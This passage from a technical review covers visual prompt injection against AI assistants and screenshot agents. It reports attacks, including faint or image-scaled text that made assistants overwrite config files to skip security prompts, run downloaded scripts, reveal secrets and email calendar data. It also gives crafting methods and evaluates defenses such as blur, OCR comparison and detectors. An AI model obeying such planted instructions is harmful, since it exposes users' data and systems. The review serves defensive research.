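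The image clearly mattered, but Chen and colleagues report no test of it without the accompanying text, which was designed to make the assistant believe that what followed came from its owner. The 90% also may not apply to hidden text, because the lettering wasn't faint, and GPT-5.5's success rate in their document test fell to zero when the line nearly matched the page.

These figures count successful writes to a file, not harm in later sessions. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence once, on a real OpenClaw assistant running Gemini 3.1 Pro. One picture and one message made the assistant overwrite TOOLS.md. The attacker then asked it to download and run a script, which it did because the altered file let it skip the usual security prompts. An attacker could delete the original messages, but the change to the file would remain until somebody noticed it or replaced the file.

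A memory entry could similarly carry an instruction forward. The OpenClaw test doesn't measure how often an assistant copies a planted sentence into its notes, because the attacks were instructions to overwrite a specific file.

Attackers can also use images to extract private information from an assistant. In another test, Chen and colleagues put invented personal details, such as health conditions and financial events, into the system prompt and told the model not to reveal them. Text planted in an image made Claude Opus 4.7 reveal the requested detail in 90% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99%. Only the user would see the reply in a private chat, but an attacker could receive it if the assistant was replying in a public channel or had a browser that could open links.

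Chen and colleagues supplied the pictures as part of the user's message. Many screenshot agents receive pictures as tool results. The researchers did not test their attack in that setting, but they expect it to work less well there because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

A defense can also block the action instead of the instruction. Cao and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's access to files, commands and network requests. Requiring the owner's approval before the assistant changes its own configuration would have stopped the OpenClaw attack, whether the instruction was faint, visible or typed, but not the Comet attack, which changed no files.

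### Reported rates and attacks outside the laboratory

Some developers publish how often prompt injections succeed against their browser agents. When Anthropic released a test version of Claude for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. According to PPC Land, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. These figures are more than a year old and describe models that Anthropic has since replaced.

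PPC Land gives only the overall rates, which can hide a weakness to text in images. If each of the 123 cases counted once, 11.2% would be about 14 successful attacks, whether all of them used text in images or none did. To judge the risk from hidden text, a reader would need a separate rate for instructions in images, along with the size and contrast of the lettering.

Attackers already plant faint instructions on real websites, but Khodayari and colleagues counted the instructions, not the agents that obeyed them.

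PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in June that Brave had found prompt injection flaws in Mozilla's Tabstack and in Cotypist, a writing assistant, and noted that running a model on the user's own device is not enough to prevent such attacks.

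## Can image preprocessing remove hidden text?

Image preprocessing changes a picture's pixels before the model receives the picture, for example by shrinking, blurring or compressing it. Like the rules that delete invisible characters from text, it follows a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on what the words mean. But it applies to the whole picture, so it can damage a footnote as easily as a planted sentence. Some kinds of preprocessing can also make hidden text easier to read.

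### What each operation does to a letter

Downsampling by averaging makes thin strokes fainter. But when an image shrinks to half its width and height, a stroke eight pixels wide keeps its full contrast in the middle. Enlarging the image afterward restores its dimensions but not the lost detail.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A number called $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. In the middle of a long, straight stroke $w$ pixels wide, the share of the original contrast that remains is

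$$\frac{\delta_{\text{after}}}{\delta_{\text{before}}} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics.

| Stroke width | Contrast left at σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 px | 68% | 38% | 16% |
| 6 px | Nearly 100% | 87% | 45% |
| 20 px | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Blur reduces the contrast of black and off-white strokes of the same width by the same proportion, so it removes small text but leaves large off-white letters almost unchanged. It also makes neighboring strokes in small print run together, which the formula doesn't account for.

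JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step set for that pattern, so amounts smaller than half a step become zero. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for the uniform tone and 50 for the finest pattern. If part of a large letter fills a whole block and is 3 levels darker than the page, it changes the amount of the uniform tone by 24, or three steps, and survives. If the strokes are only one pixel wide, the same 3-level difference is spread over many patterns, and rounding removes much of it. Many JPEG programs also store color at half the resolution of brightness, which further damages small text that differs from its background mainly in hue.

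Reducing the number of color levels works on faintness instead of size, because it merges colors that are close together.

### Sixteen gray levels

Suppose a program reduces the 256 brightness values to 16 gray levels, each covering 16 neighboring values. The lightest level covers 240 to 255. Off-white text at 252 on a white background at 255 disappears, because both values fall in that level.

If the background is 241 and the text is 238, the difference is again 3, but the two values fall in different levels. If the program spaces its 16 output grays evenly from black to white, the background becomes 255 and the text stays at 238. The difference grows from 3 to 17, and the contrast ratio rises from about 1.03:1 to 1.16:1. The new ratio is close to the lowest at which Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed most planted instructions in the Repeat-After-Me study.

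On a plain background of random brightness, text and background values 3 apart fall in different levels 3 times out of 16, or about 19% of the time. The rule would therefore erase such text in about four cases out of five and increase its contrast more than fivefold in the rest. An attacker who knows the levels and controls both colors can always choose a pair whose contrast the rule increases. Choosing the boundaries at random for each image would prevent this, but the same image would then get different results at different times.

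Text that differs from its background by 16 or more brightness levels always survives, and two of the three brightness shifts in Zhu's main experiment are at least that large. Fainter text can also survive in a photograph, because the photograph's texture scatters pixels on both sides of a brightness boundary, and more of them fall on the darker side where the letters are slightly darker. When the model's service later shrinks the picture by averaging pixels, part of the original difference returns.

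### Measured effects on planted instructions

Chen and colleagues preprocessed the documents from their tool-call test in two simple ways. In one, they saved each image as a JPEG of much lower quality. In the other, they halved each image's resolution and then restored its original size.

| Preprocessing | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
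| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but more than half of the attacks on Gemini still worked. Gemini must have read the blurred lines of text in those cases, and the letters were large enough that GPT-5.5 could probably read many of the lines too.

The attacks may have failed partly because Chen and colleagues had revised each line until it worked on one image, so any change to that image might break it. Moving Gemini's lines to other documents lowered their success rate about as much as halving the resolution did, even though the letters stayed sharp.

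Adding a system prompt that told the model to treat text in images as data worked better on Claude and Gemini than either kind of preprocessing. With that prompt and no change to the image, the attack success rate was 11% for Claude and 14% for Gemini, but 36% for GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues did not tune any attacks against the defenses, which probably makes these figures too favorable to preprocessing. They also used plainly visible letters, so the results don't show how preprocessing would affect faint ones.

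*Reading Between the Pixels* tested more operations on its black-on-white pictures of harmful requests, using a 20-pixel font.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
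| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

The milder blur had little effect, which fits the formula. Strokes in a 20-pixel font are about 2 pixels wide, so they keep about 38% of their contrast. Black text on white would still be close to 100 brightness levels from its background, while text that started only 20 levels away would be left with about 8. A blur that barely affects ordinary black print might therefore stop thin hidden text, but the experiment did not include faint text.

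The effect of noise on black print is also a poor guide to its effect on faint text. Random variation of 10 levels per pixel can hide a difference of 3 levels in any single pixel. But averaged over 100 pixels of the same stroke, the variation is only about 1 level, so a model that combines neighboring pixels could still detect the difference. Noise should therefore hide small faint letters much better than large ones.

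Rotating the image removes hardly any detail, but it roughly halved the success rate of hidden instructions for three of the four models. The study describes Claude as less affected by rotation, but its results show Claude's rate falling from 18.0% to 8.3%. Rotation probably makes the instructions harder for models to read or less likely to influence them. It would do the same to legitimate text, and a screenshot agent would also have to convert the position of every button back to the original screen.

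Liu and colleagues directly measured how coarse rendering affects the reading of legitimate text. They rendered the same documents at three page widths and three font sizes and tested how often Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed an instruction to replace its answer. Widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised that rate by more than 25 percentage points, and so did enlarging the font from 20 to 32. Coarse pages were therefore safer, but the model also answered ordinary questions less well. Its F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones, fell from 48.72 at the default setting to 42.21 at the coarsest.

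That is a loss of about 13% on questions about the documents' main text. The loss would probably be larger on questions about footnotes or fine print.

### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

Many programs use only some of an image's pixels when resizing it, rather than averaging them all as the previous examples assume. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) notes that common resizing algorithms typically select a small number of specific pixels, which makes the default settings of some widely used systems vulnerable. An attacker can change just those pixels so that one picture appears at full size and another after shrinking. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

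For example, if every fourth column of a picture is black and the rest are white, a person at a normal distance sees light gray, but a program that keeps only every fourth column may return solid black.

This is an example of aliasing, in which sampling a pattern too rarely produces a different pattern. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in a signal to reconstruct it reliably. Black columns four pixels apart need more than one sample every four pixels.

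Xiao and colleagues published the attack in 2019, using it to fool image classifiers. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, then explained why it works on so many programs. When software shrinks a row of $n$ pixels to $n'$, it moves along the row in steps of

$$\beta = \frac{n}{n'}.$$

Software that shrinks an image moves a small window across it and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside the window at each step. If the window is narrower than the step, the software skips the pixels in between. When an image shrinks from 2,048 to 512 pixels on each side, the window moves four pixels at a time. Nearest-neighbor scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel out of every 16. Bilinear scaling with a window two pixels wide uses at most a quarter of the pixels.

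The attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to an innocent picture $S$ that produces a chosen picture $T$ after scaling:

$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition keeps every pixel of the shrunken image within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size, but not which model will receive the image. Xiao and colleagues showed that an outsider can work out the method and size by sending test images to the system.

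### Defenses against scaling attacks

The cause of these attacks suggests a straightforward remedy, using every pixel when scaling an image. Area scaling gives equal weight to all the pixels it combines, so an attacker has to change far more of the picture, which makes the changes visible. In *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, one of the researchers says their analysis identified a few scaling algorithms that withstand the attack.

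For the other algorithms, Quiring and colleagues designed a filter that cleans exactly the pixels the scaling step will use and leaves most of the image unchanged, so the attacker can no longer control the result. They report that the filter prevents every variant of the attack. They also tested it against attackers who knew about it, which has been done for few of the other defenses here.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most existing defenses fail when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model that receives the shrunken picture. The attacker searches for a single change to the image that gets past the scaling step, the defense and the model. The paper tested image classifiers, which a small change can push toward the wrong label, so it is unclear how much of the problem carries over to readable instructions.

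Another option is to detect image-scaling attacks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes methods that reliably identified attacks altering the whole shrunken image, even against an attacker who adapted to the defense. The methods also performed well when the attack changed only a small part of the image, which is more relevant to a line of text.

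These preprocessing steps do not remove ordinary faint lettering. A sentence that is slightly darker than its background at full size is still slightly darker after the image is shrunk by careful averaging.

### Scaling attacks on AI products

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) extended the technique to assistants that follow instructions. In the main demonstration, a user gave a picture that looked harmless to the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrank the picture, an instruction appeared, and the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

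The assistant acted through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Zapier's default configuration for the Gemini CLI marked its tools as trusted, so they ran without the user's confirmation. The CLI also didn't show the user a preview of the shrunken image.

Trail of Bits reports successful attacks on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. The products did not all scale images the same way, so the researchers first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, to identify each product's method. The demonstrations show that these products were vulnerable in August 2025, but the researchers give no success rates, and the attacks may no longer work.

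According to a second-hand summary on the market-news site AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user first had to disable safeguards. This reported argument is partly valid for the calendar theft, which depended on automatic approval. But a user who accepted Zapier's default settings would have disabled the safeguard, perhaps without meaning to. The argument also leaves out the difference between the image the user sees and the one the model receives.

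A later conference abstract, Black Hat's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the idea to audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colors with patterns of dots. A defender who adds a processing step may therefore give attackers another way to hide instructions.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used a model's replies to adjust a scaling attack automatically. They report success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of the method against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their abstract gives 84.5%. They tested only 20 images. They report about 23 rounds of adjustment per successful attack but only about 12 calls to the model, although each round should need at least one call. They describe the changes as imperceptible but did not test this with human viewers. Because of these problems, the study deserves little weight as a measure of the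 risk.

### Words that emerge from texture

Averaging every pixel when shrinking an image stops attacks that depend on skipped pixels, but it can make hidden words easier to read when they consist of large, soft shapes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to build sentences into detailed scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth. At 512 by 512 pixels, the leaves or threads distract from the letters. Shrinking the picture removes this detail and leaves the broad light and dark areas that form the words. The shaded phrases used by İncidelen and colleagues similarly became legible at 64 by 64 pixels.

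Zhao and colleagues tested 300 images on four commercial models, asking each to describe the picture and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model reported the sentence only after the image was shrunk.

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The sharp decline limits the practical danger, since the major services keep far more than 64 pixels per side. These rates also measure how often models read the hidden text, not how often they obey it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, agents took actions related to the hidden instruction in about 4% of cases, versus about 2% for the comparison images, a difference of five or six cases out of 300.

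The method is still a useful test of preprocessing. On a separate set of 100 images, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target, its success rate was 68% without a defense. The rate was 67% with area scaling, median filtering or a light blur, 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling, and 68% with random parts of the picture hidden. All of these defenses remove or disturb fine detail, but the hidden words don't depend on it.

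Zhao and colleagues got better results from ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the text a model reads in a picture at different sizes. It makes a full-size version and nine smaller ones, using three scaling methods at each of three sizes. If text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one, ScaleGuard rejects the picture.

ScaleGuard cut the success rate of 70 new attacks from 61.4% to 24.3%. After one round of retraining the image generator on pictures that had evaded the detector, another 40 attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The retrained attack evaded ScaleGuard more often but succeeded less often even without it. An attacker who kept trying might find a better balance between evading detection and making the attack work.

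ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests. With so few pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, and the tests used matched scenes rather than a broad sample of invoices, screenshots and scanned letters. Each picture requires ten readings, and the paper does not report how long they take. ScaleGuard flags pictures that a model reads differently at different sizes, so it would miss a faint sentence that the model can read at every size.

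### Showing the user what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking large images. If an application has to transform an image, it should show the user the result, even in a command-line tool. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the original picture while the model received the shrunken one.

A preview of the shrunken image works well against scaling attacks, because the hidden instruction has to be legible at that size. A person who sees a landscape turn into a block of text will know that something is wrong. The preview must show the shrunken image at its actual pixel size, since shrinking it again for display could hide or change the words.

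Some services resize images on their own servers, so the application cannot show the user the result. A developer can often avoid this by shrinking the image to the service's published limits before sending it. The application can then show the user the same pixels that the service receives.

A preview helps much less with faint text, because off-white letters on a white page are as hard to see in an exact copy as in the original. Previews are also impractical for a screenshot agent that captures dozens of screens during a task, especially if the user delegated it in order to do something else. Trail of Bits considers it a stronger defense to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

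Avoiding downsampling prevents scaling attacks, in which resizing an image makes hidden text appear, but it also lets tiny letters reach the model that shrinking would have made unreadable. Developers have to weigh these two risks.

### How preprocessing performs on the four tests

Preprocessing needs to work on the same input the model receives, which it can do if it is the last step before the encoder. It fails if the service resizes the image again afterward, or if an agent can zoom in on the original file. An agent that zooms in may read small text in the enlarged crop that the defense erased from the overview.

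Blur, compression and scaling don't interpret words, so the requirement for a fixed rule is the easiest for them to meet. But blur only weakens a sentence, whereas a rule that deletes zero-width characters removes them completely. Whether the blurred sentence is still readable depends on the model.

Shrinking an image until planted text is hard to read does the same to legitimate text of that size. Ordinary web text in a 16-pixel font has capitals about 11 pixels tall. Many models begin to fail when capitals are 4 pixels tall, so a program would have to reduce the whole page to little more than a third of its width to shrink planted text of ordinary size that far. Planted capitals 6 pixels tall need less shrinking, but captions and fine print of the same size would disappear with them.

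Color reduction has a similar problem. To erase text that differs from its background by 32 levels, the program would have to group the grays into steps more than 32 levels wide, leaving fewer than eight shades. Photographs would break into visible bands, and pale labels could vanish. Some of the planted text would still fall on the other side of a boundary from its background, which would increase its contrast.

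Guo and Wei found that text cleaning removes about two thirds of the attacks it targets. In the Repeat-After-Me results, only one of the six combinations of model and preprocessing did as well. Halving the resolution prevented about 91% of the successful attacks on GPT-5.5, but only 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 33% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. JPEG compression prevented 24% to 55%, depending on the model.

An attacker who adapts to the preprocessing would probably get more hidden text through. Thicker strokes survive blur, larger letters survive shrinking, and a greater difference in brightness survives color reduction. But larger and darker letters are also easier for people to see, so even an imperfect filter could force attackers to use text that more users would notice. To measure how much a filter helps, researchers would have to tune hidden text to get past it, then show people the images that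 succeed and check whether they notice the text.

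## Can comparing OCR readings expose hidden text?

Blurring or compressing an image may destroy hidden text without revealing whether there was any, whereas OCR-based comparison is meant to detect it. A program either extracts the words from an image in two ways and compares the results, or compares one transcript with the page's own text. It treats words that appear in only one version as possibly hidden. ScaleGuard compares readings of a picture at several sizes. To find faint text, one reading must be able to detect text at lower contrast than the other.

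### Three ways to compare

The simplest comparison runs one OCR program twice. The program reads the image as it arrived, which gives a set of words $O$, and then reads a copy with increased contrast, which gives a set $E$. The suspected hidden text is the set difference

$$H_1 = E \setminus O,$$

meaning the words in $E$ that are missing from $O$.

Comparing readings works only if the OCR program misses the hidden text in the original. If it reads the text both times, the comparison won't reveal it. According to *PhantomLint*, Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, can read #FEFEFE letters on pure white, a difference of one brightness level. This is probably because Tesseract converts each image to pure black and white before reading it, and picks the cutoff between them based on the brightness levels in that image. In a small crop that contains only white and off-white, the cutoff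 falls between the two and the letters turn solid black. In a full screenshot with black text and photographs, the same letters would usually turn white and vanish.

A second comparison limits one of the readers on purpose. A sensitive reader extracts everything the model might be able to read, which gives a set $S$. A limited reader extracts only what a person would probably see, which gives a set $L$. The suspected hidden text is

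$$H_2 = S \setminus L.$$

This is the closest of the three to the definition of hidden text, but it requires deciding what a person would see. The program could leave out words below a size or contrast limit, but the right limit depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the light in the room. *PhantomLint* instead blurs low-contrast regions before running OCR. Blurring only roughly approximates human eyesight, because OCR can still read large off-white letters that a person could miss.

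The third comparison needs the page's code as well as a screenshot. If $D$ is the set of words in the page's own text, then

$$H_3 = O \setminus D$$

contains the words that appear on the screen but not in the code. Most of these are harmless, because logos, banners and product packaging all contain words that exist only as pixels. Faint page text is missing from $H_3$ because it is in the code. The comparison is also impossible for an uploaded photograph, which has no page text to compare.

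*PhantomLint* uses the reverse difference, $D \setminus O$, to find text that is in a document's code but not visible on the page. It first searches each block of text for phrases typical of prompt injections. If it finds one, it renders that block as an image, runs OCR on it, and reports the suspicious words that OCR did not find. It detected hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, one of them for a passage that the authors had deliberately set in very small type. Because the method starts from text blocks in the code, it would never examine a sentence that exists only inside a photograph.

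### A small example

Suppose the hotel page from the first section contains five pieces of text. The table shows which readings contain each one.

| Text on the page | Page's own text ($D$) | OCR of the original ($O$) | OCR of the enhanced copy ($E$) or sensitive reader ($S$) | Limited reader ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel's name in the heading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pale footnote about the city tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
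| "Reception" on a sign in a photograph | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted sentence in faint letters in the photograph | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planted sentence in page text that nearly matches the background | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The first comparison, $E \setminus O$, returns only the two planted sentences. The second, $S \setminus L$, returns those sentences and the footnote. The third, $O \setminus D$, returns only the harmless sign. Replacing $O$ with the sensitive reader adds the sentence in the photograph, but the program still cannot identify whether the sign or the sentence is the problem. The reverse difference, $D \setminus O$, returns only the planted page text.

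These results depend on how accurately the OCR program reads. If it can read the faint photograph the first time, $E \setminus O$ no longer contains that sentence. OCR errors add words to the difference. If a page has 500 words and the program misreads 1% of them each time, in different places, $E \setminus O$ contains about ten false entries, five from errors in the second reading and five from errors in the first. Accepting near matches and ignoring isolated words can remove many of these, since an instruction usually needs several words in a row.

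A bigger problem is that the assistant's model may be able to read a sentence that every OCR program in the comparison misses. Comparing the programs' readings would then not reveal the sentence. This could happen with handwriting, curved lettering, letters on a busy texture, or a language that the programs do not support. Using the assistant's own model as the sensitive reader would catch more of this text, but a model may omit text that it could read, or follow an instruction instead of copying it.

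### How SnapGuard works

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for screenshot agents. The detector reads each screenshot twice before the agent acts and uses no other input.

SnapGuard first makes a copy of the screenshot in which it inverts the near-white areas. If $Y$ is a pixel's gray value and $x$ is one of its color values, the new value is

$$I(x) = \begin{cases} 255 - x & \text{if } Y > 240 \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

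The inversion helps only when 240 lies between the gray values of the text and its background. Text at 235 on a white page stays at 235 while the page turns black, which raises the contrast ratio from 1.19:1 to about 17.6:1. With text at 252, both colors are above the threshold, so the copy shows text at 3 on a background of 0, which is just as faint. Gray letters on a darker gray wall do not change. The inversion would probably not have helped with the Comet attack either, because a saturated yellow has a gray value of at most about 226.

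Tesseract then reads both versions, and SnapGuard merges the results:

$$T(x) = O(x) \cup O(I(x)).$$

SnapGuard searches the merged text for four kinds of phrases: prompts to click on something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and commands to override the user's task. Reading the inverted copy helps it recover words, but it doesn't check which words appeared only there, so it treats hidden and visible phrases the same.

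SnapGuard also measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image. If $g$ is the size of the brightness change at a pixel, the score is the variance

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2.$$

Du and colleagues treat a score under 4,450 as suspicious, a limit they chose so that no more than 5% of harmless images would fall below it. Two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. They argue that malicious content tends to make an image unusually smooth. That may be true of some attacks, but a faint sentence would hardly change the score of an ordinary page, because black text and photographs produce much stronger edges.

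### SnapGuard's results

Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with several other detectors, including GPT-4o prompted to detect attacks, on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images from a public benchmark. The table gives the share of images each detector flagged.

| Images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added through page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-up windows | 70% | 84% |
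| Posts on sites such as Reddit (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser use | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 81% | 93% |
| Altered product pictures, on their own | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product pictures, in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Pixel changes across a whole page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Harmless images containing text | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks and mistakenly flagged 9% of harmless screenshots, averaged with every category weighted equally regardless of size. When the attack was an altered product picture in a screenshot, SnapGuard detected 13%, which is no better than the 14% of harmless screenshots it flagged by mistake.

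The instructions in pop-ups, posts and VPI-Bench are plainly visible, so the 66% is not a detection rate for hidden text. Du and colleagues give one example with concealed words, a screenshot that looked like an ordinary government form. OCR on the original found only the form's text, but OCR on the inverted copy found fragments of an instruction to abandon the user's task.

To measure how much the inversion contributes, the researchers removed it and ran OCR on the original alone. The detection rate fell from 66% to 57% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 8%. They also report that the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The 0.64 doesn't quite match the reported rates, because the calculation that gives 0.75 with the inversion gives about 0.69 without it. The nine-percentage-point gain in detection is therefore a safer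 measure of the inversion's benefit than the drop in F1.

SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per image, nearly all of it for OCR, while GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds. That difference would noticeably slow an agent that takes a screenshot at every step. But GPT-4o reportedly raised no false alarms, which matters more than its slightly lower F1 score of 0.71 when attacks are rare.

### When attacks are rare

About 70% of the images in the SnapGuard test were malicious, whereas nearly all the pages that people visit are harmless. If $p$ is the share of images that contain an attack, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

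$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With the benchmark's mix of images, about 94% of SnapGuard's alarms would be real. The share would be much lower if only one image in 1,000 contained an attack, a rate assumed here for illustration. Among 100,000 images, SnapGuard would catch 66 of the 100 attacks and flag about 8,991 of the 99,900 harmless images. Only 66 of about 9,057 alarms, or 0.7%, would be real. With the 14% false-alarm rate for screenshots, the share would fall to about 0.5%.

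An agent that captures 50 screenshots during a task would get about seven false alarms. Blocking the page each time would make the agent useless, and asking the user each time would teach them to approve everything.

At this attack rate and SnapGuard's detection rate, half of the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate were about 1 in 1,500. The test contained 948 harmless images, too few to show that any detector has a false-alarm rate that low. GPT-4o raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, roughly 15% of its alarms would be real.

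*PhantomLint* reduces false alarms by reporting only passages that both contain a suspicious phrase and fail the visibility check. Its false-alarm rate on conference papers was 0.092%. At that rate, about half of its alarms would be real if one document in 1,000 had a hidden prompt and it found them all. SnapGuard could apply the same rule by requiring the phrase to appear only in the inverted copy. It would then miss visible instructions, but it would no longer raise an alarm over a visible "click here" button.

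### Other detectors for screenshots

Du and colleagues gave transcripts from DeepSeek-OCR to five existing text detectors, and all five missed most of the attacks. Four of them found 0%, 2%, 2% and 7% of the attacks on average. The fifth, PromptArmor, which uses another language model to find and remove injected instructions, found 29%.

The researchers say the rates are low because many of the attacks contain no explicit instruction or conceal it. This is true of the altered pictures, but PromptArmor found 76% and 78% of the VPI-Bench attacks from the same kind of transcript, so the words must have been in the transcripts. The other four detectors still missed all or nearly all of these attacks. A transcript helps only if the detector recognizes the attack in it. DeepSeek-OCR was also slow, averaging 79 seconds per screenshot.

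JailGuard compares a model's responses instead of transcripts. It gives the model several slightly altered copies of an image and raises an alarm if the responses disagree. In the SnapGuard test, it flagged 8% of attacks and 28% of harmless images.

Training a detector on web pages works much better. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections on web pages, includes a test on full-page screenshots.

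| Detector | F1 score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for the task | 93.32 | 6.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 28.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 33.83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.46 | 12.47% |

The last four are general models that received only a prompt. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.43 when it read the pages as text and less than half that when it read screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score dropped by only about five points. A detector's results on text are therefore a poor predictor of its results on images.

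If half of the screenshots contained an attack, BrowseSafe-Guard's accuracy implies that it caught about 93% of the attacks. If only one page in 1,000 contained an attack, about 1.5% of its alarms would be real. These overall rates don't show how well it finds faint text.

### Attacks without any letters

A pixel noise attack contains no words, so every reading of the picture gives the same result and the difference is empty.

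*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on agents that shop and make bookings. These agents choose from a list of labeled items on the page. The attacker controls one item's picture, such as a product photo, and changes each color value by no more than 16 levels out of 255. In 2,250 tasks, the agents clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average, although they had chosen a different item when the picture was unaltered.

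The researchers also tried defenses that look for injected text or inconsistent descriptions. A detector that searches the page's text for prompt injections left the attack's success rate at 86.5%. A defense that captions each image separately and compares the caption with the agent's own interpretation left it at 90.5%. The second result is especially relevant here because that defense also compares two readings of the same image. The attack changed which item the agent chose without making the descriptions disagree.

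This attack needs full access to the model while the attacker prepares the picture. When Han and colleagues tried the pictures on models from other families, the success rate was only 4.5% to 23.8%. Faint writing doesn't need this access, so it is easier to use against a commercial assistant whose model is secret.

SnapGuard flagged 53% of WebInject's altered pages and 75% of the altered product pictures it was given on their own. Since these attacks contain no written instructions, the smoothness score probably accounts for most of the detections. The score may reflect the type of picture as well as the attack, because product photos often have plain backgrounds. Testing unaltered versions of the same photos would show whether it does.

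### Giving the model a transcript

Some defenses give the model an OCR transcript along with the image, without comparing readings, in the hope that the model will rely on the transcript. Chen and colleagues tested three versions of this defense against the attack lines from their tool-call experiment, using GPT-5-mini for OCR.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
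| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Transcript with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing the injection from the transcript was the least effective because the model still received the original image, with the planted line in it.

The second version included a warning not to follow any instruction that appeared in the image but not in the transcript. To comply, the model had to find those instructions itself and then ignore them. Claude usually did, but GPT-5.5 often did not. A program that compared the image text with the transcript would find the same differences for every model.

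The complete transcript worked best on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, even though it contained the planted line. Warnings before and after the transcript labeled it as untrusted data, so the attacker's exact words reached the model marked as something not to obey. Much of the benefit may come from the warnings alone, since a system prompt with a similar warning and no OCR had already stopped most of the attacks on Claude and Gemini.

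The attack lines were the same visible, unadapted ones used in the preprocessing test, so comparing what people and models can read would have found nothing.

### Storing a transcript instead of the image

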